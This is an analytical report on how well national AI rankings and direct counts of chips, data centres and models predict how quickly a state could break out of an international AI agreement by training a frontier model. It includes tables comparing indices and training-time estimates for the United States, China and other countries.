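| France | 2 | 76.27 | 97.18 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 72.49 | 68.93 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 69.85 | 94.01 |
| South Korea | 5 | 68.21 | 79.23 |
| Germany | 6 | 73.28 | 82.89 |
| Singapore | 7 | 74.46 | 92.50 |
| China | 8 | 78.36 | 49.02 |
| Estonia | 21 | 54.29 | 99.63 |
| India | 27 | 63.31 | 79.07 |
| Taiwan | 31 | 57.03 | 69.45 |

Estonia has 1.4 million inhabitants and no large AI cluster, yet it ranks six places above India, whose government programme alone offers 38,000 AI chips. India gains 2.3 points on Estonia through better infrastructure but loses 3.1 on public sector adoption, where Estonia has the highest score in the world.

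Public sector adoption also explains China's eighth place. China ranks second for AI infrastructure and for development and diffusion. If its public sector adoption score matched the Netherlands', its total would rise by almost seven points, and it would rank second overall, ahead of France, without any additional chips.

The ranks are also less stable than they look. China rose from 23rd to eighth in one year, but Oxford Insights changed the index's central question and whole framework in the same year. The December version ranked China sixth, South Korea eighth and Taiwan 26th (Cruz, 2025, *Philippines improves seven spots in government AI readiness index*). Oxford Insights then had to correct the results in January, which moved South Korea to fifth and Taiwan to 31st.

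### The IMF's AI Preparedness Index

The IMF's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 countries, with data as of 2023. According to the IMF's method note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, the index is a simple average of four dimensions: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour market policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. For each dimension, the IMF rescales the indicators by min-max normalisation and averages them.

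Digital infrastructure has ten indicators. Five are the numbers of internet users, landline telephones, mobile subscribers, fixed broadband subscriptions and wireless broadband subscriptions per 100 inhabitants. The others are the cost of internet access, secure internet servers per million people, the reliability of the postal service, the use of mobile phones for online transactions, and the government's online services. The IMF includes the postal service because a reliable one depends on advanced logistics, digital technology and skilled workers.

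None of the ten infrastructure indicators measures the ability to train a large model. The secure-server indicator sounds the closest, but it counts encryption certificates for websites. The index does not count AI chips, data centres or electricity, so a government could buy a million H100s without changing its infrastructure score. If the ten indicators have equal weight, landlines make up 2.5% of the whole index.

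The rest of the index is no closer to measuring how fast a state could train a frontier model. Human capital includes literacy, the share of graduates with science and engineering degrees, and the flexibility of wages. Innovation includes tariffs, bank lending, and one indicator of research and patents in frontier technologies. Nearly all the indicators are rates, shares or survey answers, so the index mostly measures intensity and has the same weakness as Tortoise's intensity score.

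Singapore ranked first for 2023, followed by Denmark, the United States, the Netherlands and Estonia. Denmark's national AI supercomputer, Gefion, opened in 2024 with 1,528 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it would take 26 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but could pass MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 19 days. American companies also have data centres in Denmark, but seizing them would raise the same problems as in India.

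The IMF says its index focuses on preparedness to adopt AI "rather than on invention leadership", and advises against using it for rankings because several indicators rest on people's perceptions. It gives Taiwan no score because it had less than a quarter of the data it needed on Taiwan's digital infrastructure. Stanford's tool also omits Taiwan.

### How far the rankings disagree

Levy Yeyati compared seven indices and found that a country's standing depends heavily on the index used, so Singapore, Estonia or China may each appear as a global leader. Estonia came fifth in the IMF's index but 32nd in Tortoise's. China came second in Tortoise's and Stanford's but much lower in those of the IMF and Oxford Insights. The gap between a country's best and worst rank was 4 places for the United States, 12 for the United Kingdom, 31 for China and 61 for India.

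These gaps somewhat exaggerate the disagreement because the lists differ in length. Last place in Stanford's tool is 36th, while a country can rank 170th in the IMF's index. Correlations between the scores avoid this problem.

| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise and Stanford | 0.88 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise and the OECD's digital economy index | 0.05 |
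| Stanford and the Global Index on Responsible AI | −0.44 |

The average correlation between the five main indices was 0.47. It fell to 0.33 when Levy Yeyati added two that focus on AI governance and human rights. But the two readiness indices agree closely with each other, and so do Tortoise's and Stanford's, which give more weight to building AI. The weak correlation is between the IMF's readiness index and Stanford's index. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring different things under similar names.

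In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per person and a marker for Latin American countries together account for 43% of the variation in the IMF's scores and 39% in Oxford Insights', but only 3% in Stanford's. This may be partly because rich countries tend to have good broadband and competent ministries, whatever their size. Stanford's narrower coverage probably also contributes. Its 36 countries are a much less varied group than the IMF's 174, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation.

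Indices can also disagree when they appear to measure the same thing. Across six of the seven, the scores for innovation and research had an average correlation of only 0.58. For public sector adoption, France has the third-highest score of 195 countries in Oxford Insights' index (97.18) but came last of ten in the Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026. Min (2026) reported for Euronews that nearly half of French public servants had never used AI at work.

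ITIF's *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (2026) explains that this index comes from a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants. The survey covers employees' enthusiasm, tools and support at work, while Oxford Insights looks at digital policy and online services. Both results may be right, since France can have excellent government websites and civil servants who seldom use chatbots. Neither fact affects how fast it could train a model.

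### France, the United States and Norway level

The 2026 FNTV Global AI Economy Index, which Fierce Network published in an opinion article, ranks 24 economies by their capacity to turn AI into economic production while keeping control of the systems involved. China comes first with 96.0, followed by South Korea and Sweden. The United States is tenth with 88.7, between France at 88.8 and Norway at 88.5.

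The score is the average of six equally weighted layers: governance and execution, utilities, connectivity, AI and computing, productive deployment, and operational sovereignty. Productive deployment includes industrial robots and the use of AI in factories, ports and power systems. Training hardware falls within the AI and computing layer, along with research, cloud services and data. The United States has vastly more training hardware than Norway, but that layer can contribute at most a sixth of the total score. Fierce Network warns that small differences between scores mean little and treats the three countries as a cluster. It also says the United States would rise to third if AI and computing had more weight.

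Fierce Network also tested a geometric mean, which multiplies the layers instead of adding them and so penalises a serious weakness. The United States stayed tenth. The penalty is mild with six equal layers, even though multiplication seems closer to the breakout formula. A country that scores 100 on five layers and 50 on the sixth has an arithmetic mean of 91.7 and a geometric mean of 89.1. But if the 50 meant half as many chips, its training run would take twice as long.

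Two of the layers are useful for judging breakout. The utilities layer covers electricity, grid capacity and cooling, which the IMF leaves out. The operational sovereignty layer covers a country's ability to replace suppliers and keep its systems running under disruption, which a state that broke an AI agreement would probably face. The layer scores would be more useful to an inspector than the total, though some rest on structured judgements where no comparable statistics exist.

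### What readiness adds to a breakout estimate

All these indices are reasonable for their intended purposes. A minister who wants to bring AI into schools and hospitals needs to know about broadband, skills and data protection, and has little use for a count of H100s. Some of the strengths they measure would also help a state organise a large training project. A capable administration can approve a building, connect it to the grid and pay contractors sooner, and a reliable power supply removes one cause of delay.

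In the breakout formula, these strengths mainly reduce preparation time. Suppose country E has an excellent administration and 10,000 H100s and can get a data centre ready in four months, while country F has a slow administration and 100,000 H100s and needs two years.

| Training compute | Country E | Country F |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 months | 24 months |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 52 months | 29 months |

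For the larger run, E's 20-month head start matters much less than F's extra chips. For the smaller run, the difference in administration determines the result, but only because the example assumes that both countries must build a new data centre. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about a month on 1,000 H100s, which draw only about 1.6 megawatts, so F could probably house them in an existing data centre and start within weeks.

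Readiness scores also may not show whether a government has the kind of administration a breakout needs. The IMF combines government effectiveness with "voice and accountability", roughly how far citizens can choose and criticise their rulers. Free elections and a free press would, if anything, make a secret project harder. North Korea ranks 167th in Oxford Insights' index and scores 3.75 out of 100 for public sector adoption, yet it has built nuclear weapons. A government that provides hardly any online services can still concentrate money, engineers and electricity on one military programme.

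An analyst who already knows what chips and power supply a country has could reasonably use its administrative record to adjust the estimated preparation time by some months, but a low readiness score is a weak reason to add years.

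## Direct counts of chips, data centres and models

A count of a country's AI chips can go into the breakout formula without weighting or normalisation. Fast broadband can't make up for missing chips in the count, and one country's total doesn't change when another country buys more. But chips are hard to count accurately because most owners don't publish how many they have.

### National shares of computing power

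In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) give the United States about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They use these shares to argue that no middle-sized country could reach the frontier alone, and they want such countries to pool their chips. The American and Chinese figures come from Epoch AI, which compared the chip clusters it knew of in May 2025.

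Epoch AI published newer shares in October 2026, based on customs records. *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a report from Taiwan, says the American share of new computing power rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. The drop in China's reported share from 15% to 10% is weak evidence of a decline, since Epoch AI used a different method.

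Stanford HAI puts the world's stock at about 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Applying the newer shares to that total gives these rough figures:

| | Share | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 12.3 million |
| China | 10% | 1.7 million |
| All other countries | 18% | 3.1 million |

India's national programme has 38,000 chips, about 0.2% of the total. The total is probably too low. It rose by 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but only 0.5 million in the fourth, which suggests that some sales data had not yet come in.

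The unit matters as well. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number but only 10% of the computing power, so its average chip is about half as fast as the average elsewhere. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so one Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. For a chip with no 8-bit mode, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit speed. If it still divides by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice the H100's 16-bit speed, it counts such a chip at half its value for a 16-bit training run.

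### How analysts make these estimates

Analysts estimate how many chips of each type have been sold worldwide from the revenue that designers such as Nvidia report. To estimate who bought Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half its data centre revenue. It divides that half among Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle using analysts' estimates, and checks the result against each company's capital spending. Epoch AI still lists a significant minority of chips under "Other" owners.

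Customs records help show where a chip went after the buyer identified in sales data paid for it. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late step in manufacturing, so Epoch AI can follow them from there. The records are less reliable when a second country re-exports the chips. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. An analyst using only Malaysia's records would assume that most of those servers were still in Malaysia.

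Other estimates add up individual clusters, using company statements, news reports and building permits where these are public. The 75% and 15% shares come from such a list, which covers only a small part of the world's chips. Abecassis and colleagues show 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries. Together these are about 8% of the 17.1 million. *US vs China*, an unsigned web page, estimates that the list covers 10–20% of world cluster performance.

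The sample is so small that a few additions can change the result. *US vs China* quotes an earlier count from the same Epoch AI database, which put the United States at 850,000 H100-equivalents and China at 110,000 in March 2025. That ratio is 7.7 to 1, compared with 4.7 to 1 in the figures Abecassis and colleagues use for October. Some of the change may be real growth in China, but newly discovered clusters could explain much of it. The European figures are even more fragile. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 GPUs, so if each is worth about one H100, it alone makes up nearly a third of the 79,000 for the other G7 countries.

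Satellite images can help when an owner publishes little about a site. Chips turn electricity into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a data centre gives some idea of how much power the chips inside can use. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* combines images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with a model of its cooling equipment, company disclosures and information about which chips were available. It estimates 170 megawatts for the computing equipment and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The method works less well if the owner has installed the cooling but not all the chips, or if analysts misjudge which chips are inside.

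### How many chips China has

Estimates for China differ by more than a factor of ten:

| Basis of the estimate | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Known clusters, October 2025 | 231,000 |
| 10% of the world total, end of 2025 | about 1.7 million |
| Total implied by Epoch AI's smuggling estimate, end of 2025 | about 2 million |
| ChinaTalk, from supply | about 2.7 million |
| ChinaTalk, from demand | about 2.8 million |

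The lowest figure, 231,000, comes from Epoch AI's data on Chinese clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats these data as a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. China's true total is therefore very unlikely to be near that figure.

Smuggling causes much of the remaining uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's total. Every smuggled chip must be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold, so Epoch AI estimated the number both from reports of diversion and from the number of Chinese sellers and the volumes they handle. The two estimates overlapped substantially. If the rest of China's stock is about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, the range for smuggling alone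 puts the total between 1.6 and 2.9 million.

More recently, *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At 1.6 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling, that would be about 940,000 H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range. The computing power would be greater if many of the chips were newer models that do more work per watt.

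ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply of computing power at 2.7 million by adding up chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western cloud services. A companion ChinaTalk article estimates that China's AI industry needs 2.8 million to train and run its models. The close match offers limited reassurance because the second article's author admits to a good deal of guesswork. The supply figure also includes chips rented in other countries.

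Some estimates, including the Chinese figure in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), leave out smuggled chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses this ownership data to put China's share at around 11%, measured in gigawatts. China's share of computing power is lower than that if its chips do less work per watt than the world average.

### Data centres and megawatts

Stanford HAI counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. Germany has 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. Commentators cite the American number when they discuss AI. For example, Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds* describes a trade report that says American purchases of advanced AI-related products have tripled since 2023. The report links the increase to the country's dominance in AI services and its 5,427 data centres,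 45% of the world total.

A data centre may hold only websites or bank records and have no AI chips. By Stanford HAI's count, the United Kingdom has more data centres than China, and Russia has more than Japan (251 against 222). Stanford HAI warns that these numbers do not reflect a building's size, computing capacity or use. The count may also be incomplete, since *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) tracks more than 1,000 facilities in China, over twice Stanford HAI's number.

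Everlyn and colleagues also measure power capacity, which at least takes size into account. They put US capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and China's at more than 24. But these figures appear to cover all data centres, and Stanford HAI estimates that AI data centres worldwide had only 29.6 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Everlyn and colleagues note that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15.

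The size of the American lead therefore depends heavily on what an analyst counts:

| Quantity | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 5,427 | 449 | 12 |
| Data centre power | 56 GW | 24 GW | 2.3 |
| AI computing power | 72% of world | 10% of world | 7 |
| One large AI site | about 1.2 million H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 14 |

The bottom row compares SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, with Huawei's site at Horinger. Cottier (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimates that Horinger has 7% of Colossus 2's computing power, which implies that Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of Colossus 2's computing equipment at 946 megawatts. Colossus 2 therefore gets about two and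 a half times as much computing power per megawatt as Horinger. An inspector who compared the sites only by electricity use would greatly underestimate the difference in computing power.

Even a count in H100-equivalents can mislead if it includes chips not yet installed. Voronoi, a data graphics website, lists the United Arab Emirates as having more than 23 million H100-equivalents from around 188,000 chips. That is more than Stanford HAI's total for the whole world, and it would require each chip to be as fast as 120 H100s. The figure probably includes planned data centres. An analyst who used it would rank the Emirates far above China, which the same source lists at 400,000 H100-equivalents.

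### Models as evidence of working teams

American developers released 50 notable models in 2025, Chinese developers 30 and South Korean developers five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom have one each in Stanford HAI's chart. The numbers come from Epoch AI's hand-picked list, which does not include every model. A model counts towards a country's total if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so one model can count for several countries.

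Past models are evidence of training experience, which a chip count does not measure. To finish a large model, a team has to prepare the data, keep thousands of chips working together, and notice and fix problems during training. A government that can call on a team that has done this would lose less time to failed runs. South Korea's five models are therefore a good sign that it has people with this experience, whatever its share of the world's chips.

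Model counts are much weaker evidence of hardware. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours to train its V3 model. A cluster of 10,000 such chips could do that in under 12 days.

Counting models can also overstate the number of teams. OpenAI released 19 of the American models and Google 12, while Alibaba released 11 of the Chinese ones. Companies produced more than 90% of all notable models in 2025, so in most countries a government would have to recruit its specialists from private firms.

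### A 2.7% lead and 23 times the investment

In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7%, according to Stanford HAI, although private investment in AI was 23 times larger in the United States. Neither figure is enough to conclude that China needs hardly any time to catch up or that money makes little difference.

*US vs China* traces the 2.7% gap to Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. The best models are rated around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. Under the usual chess formula, the stronger model would win about 56% of comparisons. Most users would hardly notice the difference, but their everyday questions may not reveal which model is better at hard research. The percentage means little because the scale has no natural zero. *US vs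 China* contrasts the 2.7% with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in early 2023, but those seem to be differences in test scores, which are on another scale.

The investment ratio overstates the difference in resources because, like the investment figures in Stanford's ranking, it leaves out government money and large companies' own spending. Abecassis and colleagues cite forecasts that American companies would spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, compared with nearly $100 billion of spending in China, a ratio of about three to one. Private investment also changes quickly. Prabhakar and colleagues put it at $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China in 2024, a ratio of about 12 to one.

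More recent assessments measure the gap in months, which is more useful for estimating breakout. Prabhakar and colleagues report that by mid-2026 independent assessments put leading Chinese models three to eight months behind the strongest closed American ones. In November, Dan Wang wrote in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that American developers were six to nine months ahead and had roughly seven times as much computing power. The lead may have grown since the summer, but the two ranges overlap and come from different sources. Neither range gives much support to the idea that China has almost caught up.

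Chinese teams can build models within several months of the frontier with far fewer chips, so lack of skill would probably not delay a Chinese breakout for long. But part of their progress comes from following American developers, so this does not show how fast they would advance alone.

### The United States and China in the breakout formula

The table compares the two countries for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with the same chip speed and utilisation as before and no preparation time. The first two rows use 12.3 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 1.7 million for China.

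| Chips used | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Every chip in the country | 28 hours | 8.5 days |
| One chip in ten | 12 days | 85 days |
| Colossus 2 or Horinger alone | 12.5 days | 179 days |

No country could put all its chips into one run, so the top row is a theoretical minimum. The middle row is more realistic, and even there China would need less than three months. The uncertainty about smuggling changes this result only moderately. A tenth of China's chips would take 90 days if it has 1.6 million H100-equivalents, and 50 days if it has 2.9 million.

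The American lead matters more for a larger run. A run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take 20 times as long as the table shows, so with a tenth of its chips the United States would need about eight months and China nearly five years. To finish much sooner, China would have to use a much larger share of its chips or add to its stock. Horinger alone could complete a run at MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than nine hours.

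### Control, location and other uses

A country's total includes chips that belong to many owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The share located in the United States is similar, but it covers a different set of chips because these companies also have data centres abroad. Ownership also does not show who uses the chips, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. A government that wanted to combine their researchers with enough hardware would therefore need several companies to cooperate.

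Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, but nobody knows how many. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range from 670,000 H100-equivalents, which covers known rentals, to about 9 million, which covers everything that might be available to rent worldwide. Rented chips could help a state train a model before anyone noticed a violation, but the owners could switch them off as soon as they learned of the violation.

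The chips also have to work together. The facilities that Everlyn and colleagues track in China average about 24 megawatts. At Horinger's efficiency, a facility of that size would hold only around 11,000 H100-equivalents even if it contained nothing but AI chips, and it would take more than three and a half years to complete the run in the table. Developers can divide a run among several sites, but they usually lose some speed.

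CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the National Unified Computing Power Network, which China launched in 2022 to share computing capacity across the country. The target was more than 300 exaflops by 2025, with 60% in designated hubs. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it is equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. Such a network can send separate jobs to whichever centre has room, but spreading one training run across distant centres is much harder.

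China could offset much of the American lead by pooling its chips. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts that lead at nine to one but considers the objection that China might combine its chips while the United States could not. In the table above, China would need 8.5 days with all its chips, while the United States would need 12 days with a tenth of its own.

A count of existing chips also leaves out how quickly a country could replace or add to them. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. If an agreement stopped foreign chip sales to China, the country would therefore depend mainly on the chips it already had.

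Most of those chips are already in use for other work. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power goes to users other than the leading AI developers. In China, ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone serves 345 million people a month. A government could probably divert one chip in ten without much disruption. If it took most of them, popular services would slow down or stop, and foreign inspectors would have good reason to ask why.

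## What the rankings share and where they mislead

The table compares three of the rankings with two direct measures for seven countries. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Country | Stanford rank (2024 data) | Tortoise rank (2024 edition) | ISTIC rank (2025 data) | Notable models in 2025 | Share of AI computing power added since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | 59 | 72% |
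| China | 2 | 2 | 2 | 35 | about 10% |
| India | 3 | 10 | – | – | – |
| South Korea | 4 | 6 | – | 8 | – |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 4 | – | 1 | – |
| France | – (6 for 2023) | 5 | – | 1 | – |
| United Arab Emirates | – (5 for 2023) | 20 | – | – | – |

The bracketed ranks come from Stanford's November 2024 release, which used the older method. For 2024, LatestLY's *Global AI Race* puts France somewhere below India. Liu's report of ISTIC's July 2026 results names no country below second place. The model counts come from a revised chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index report, and the chapter's chart leaves out India and the Emirates. The counts are higher than in the chapter's first version because Epoch AI keeps adding past models to the list they are based on.

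All three rankings put the United States first and China second, and so do the model counts and the hardware shares. But the ranks don't show how large the gap is. The American share of computing power is about seven times China's.

From third place down, the rankings disagree and have little visible connection with hardware. India's public computing programme, the most easily counted part of the country's computing power, holds about 0.2% of the world's AI computing power. South Korea produced eight notable models in 2025 and Britain and France one each, yet Tortoise ranks South Korea below both. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that Britain, Germany and Japan, all traditional supercomputing powers, now play marginal roles in AI supercomputing.

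The rankings cannot be correlated with hardware here because only two of the seven countries have a figure for hardware share. Five countries have both a Stanford and a Tortoise rank, and the rank correlation between the two is 0.6, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. All of this agreement comes from the two leaders, since the other three countries (India, South Korea and the United Kingdom) are in opposite orders, with a correlation of −1. Stanford's order matches the model counts for the four countries that have both figures, but a random ordering of four countries would match one time in 24.

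### Yearly activity and existing stocks

Most indicators in these rankings measure one year's activity, such as papers published, money raised or models released. But a training run depends on what a country has accumulated, above all its chips. The supercomputer indicators are an exception, because they count machines already in operation.

Stanford's 2024 method scored countries on net migration of AI talent, which can mislead readers about breakout speed. According to Stanford HAI, the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year alone. This fall would lower the American score and make an American breakout look slower, but the United States still has more AI talent than any other country, and the people who would do the work are already there. If the decline continued for a decade, it would start to affect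 how fast the country could train a frontier model.

A good year for investment has the opposite effect. Liu reports that British AI companies raised so much venture capital in 2025 that the United Kingdom gained nearly 35 points on that indicator in ISTIC's index. Little of the money can have become working data centres by the end of the year, and start-ups spend a good part of it on salaries. The higher score therefore overstates how fast Britain could have trained a frontier model.

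Model counts can also stay level while breakout times fall sharply. American developers released 61 notable models in 2023 and 59 in 2025. Over the same two years, the world's stock of AI chips grew from 1.57 million H100-equivalents to 17.07 million by Stanford HAI's figures, and most of the new computing power went to the United States. The series covers some manufacturers only from 2024, so the true growth was somewhat smaller. Even so, the shortest possible American training time fell by something like 90%, a change that the yearly model count did not reflect.

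### Old data in a fast-growing market

Stanford's latest ranking covers 2024, so its data were almost two years old by December 2026. ISTIC was quicker and published its scores for 2025 in July 2026. The IMF's index still uses data as of 2023.

A delay of a year or two matters more in a ranking of AI power than in one of, say, literacy, because computing power grows so quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that pace, quarterly sales in late 2026 are about six times what they were in late 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total stock, which includes chips from earlier years, has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022.

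Individual developers have grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had access to 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and 1.7 million in 2025. The 2025 figure roughly equals China's entire stock at the end of that year, if China held 10% of the world total. An index whose data end in 2024 misses this growth.

If a country keeps buying chips, old data overstate how long it would take to train a frontier model. A country with 40,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 would have needed about 12 months for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If its stock grew as fast as the world's, it would have had about 99,000 a year later and needed less than five months for the same run.

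Fresher data would not fully solve the problem, because the scores are relative. If every country's stock grew to two and a half times its size in a year, min-max normalisation would give each country the same score as before. The ranking would be accurate and up to date, but it would not show that every country's training time had fallen by 60%. An agreement that gives inspectors eight months to act could therefore become unworkable without any change in the ranking.

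Export policy can change a country's position faster than any index can record. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the American government approved licences for that many Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. The records describe the chips as "Approved, not shipped", so they may never arrive. If they all arrived, and each was equivalent to one H100, China's stock would rise from about 1.7 million to 2.6 million. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on a tenth of China's chips would then take 56 days instead of 85.

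### Location and control

Publishers of rankings usually credit a country with whatever is located or headquartered there, but the two can differ greatly. *AI supply chain country report*, by Liu and Turobov (2026) of the University of Cambridge, divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which countries hold a position in each. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but production and operations on Swiss territory account for only one. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through activity on its territory, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov add that neither kind of link establishes government control.

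A count by territory makes breakout look faster for a country that hosts foreign data centres. If a country has 5,000 H100s of its own and an American company keeps another 95,000 there, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 145 days on all 100,000 chips but almost eight years on the country's own. Seizing the company's chips would raise the same problems as in India.

Rankings can also understate how fast a state could train a frontier model. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but the United Kingdom is credited with only one notable model in 2025, while Google as a whole released 14. The British figure therefore probably understates how many people in the country know how to train a large model. Similarly, an analyst who relies on official trade figures will miss chips smuggled into China and so overestimate how long a Chinese breakout would take. To find such chips, Epoch AI used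 interviews, sale contracts and photographs from the Chinese resale market, evidence that no ranking uses.

Ownership also gives an incomplete picture of how much computing power is available for training. Epoch AI points out that much of Google's computing power is unavailable to Google DeepMind, because Google rents it to other companies or needs it for other work. A government would have to know who owns the chips, who is using them, and how quickly it could make both parties give them up.

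Stanford HAI counts 85 public or public-private AI supercomputers in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and 41 in North America. Counting only these machines comes closer to measuring direct government control, but it doesn't account for their size and leaves out the private clusters that hold most American chips. Anyone using the count to measure breakout capacity would conclude that China has twice as much as North America.

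### Model weights and private know-how

None of these rankings records who has the weights of the strongest models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model or train it further. Stanford's 2024 method did count "open access" foundation models, but it credited them to the country that made them, even though every other country can download them too.

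States with few chips could use published weights to break out faster than the rankings suggest. For example, a state with 10,000 H100s would need four years to train a model requiring 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from scratch. If a published model had already received nine-tenths of that training and the state could simply continue from there, it would need 145 days. The saving could be much smaller, since further training of an older model may not produce the same result as a new design. An agreement that counts the computing power used for the starting model would treat the continued training as a violation from the first day.

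Developers generally keep the weights of their strongest models. In 2025, 47 of the 102 notable models were available only through an online interface, which customers can use without obtaining the weights (Stanford HAI). A government might compel such a developer on its territory to hand over the weights, and could then start its attempt from a frontier model. Because of this possibility, the rankings make an American breakout look slower than it would be. The same is true to a lesser extent of China, whose developers also have strong models.

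Training methods are just as hard to see. Developers released 81 of those 102 models without their training code and made the code open source for only four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used or how long training took for several of their largest models. Two countries with equal research scores could therefore need very different amounts of computing power to train the same model.

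AI models also help researchers write code, plan experiments and find faults in a training run. If that help halved the work of preparing a run, a team that would otherwise need eight months could start after four. A state that relies on foreign models might lose access as soon as it broke an agreement, whereas a state with its own model weights would not. The rankings therefore miss an advantage that matters most after a violation, and a direct count of chips would miss it too.

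### The case for the rankings

The publishers can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that none of them offered a breakout estimate. Fattorini and colleagues set out to measure AI activity in general, and they warn that composite indices can oversimplify. It would be unfair to call such an index a failure for not predicting how long a secret training run would take.

But the publishers also write that policymakers need such metrics to understand AI's geopolitical impact. Officials who use the tool for this will eventually ask which countries could build a dangerous system, and a single national score looks like an answer. The publishers' defence protects them from blame, but it doesn't give officials a better estimate of which countries could build one.

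A more useful defence of the rankings is that the ingredients of AI development tend to occur together. Rich countries with good universities attract companies, which buy chips, and the chips attract more engineers. A ranking built from papers and start-ups might therefore sort countries roughly by breakout capacity without measuring it directly.

The rankings are useful for identifying the leading countries. The two countries that lead all three received about 82% of the computing power added since 2022, so the top two places show where most of the hardware is. The United States' clear lead also seems right. An analyst could reasonably use the rankings for a first sorting of countries into groups, for example to decide where a small team of inspectors should begin its research.

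Lower in the rankings, the link between research strength and hardware has probably weakened. When governments and universities bought most of the largest computers, hardware tended to go where there was a strong scientific tradition. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the decline of Britain, Germany and Japan in AI supercomputing to the dominance of large American companies. These companies choose sites for commercial reasons, so a country can have far more or far fewer chips than its research strength would suggest. An index can also differ greatly from a ranking by hardware, as Fierce Network's did when it placed the United States tenth.

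The third defence, which also applies to India, is that a country can buy chips and train engineers over several years, so investment and talent deserve more weight. The table compares country G, which has 10,000 H100s and can steadily add 50,000 a year, with country H, which has 60,000 and can add none. It assumes that neither country needs preparation time and that G can add new chips to the run as they arrive.

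| Training compute | Country G | Country H |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 13 months | 8 months |
| 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3.8 years | 6.6 years |

H would finish the smaller run first because it already has the chips. G's ability to buy more chips matters far more than H's head start for the larger run, so a ranking that rewards investment would put the two countries in the right order there.

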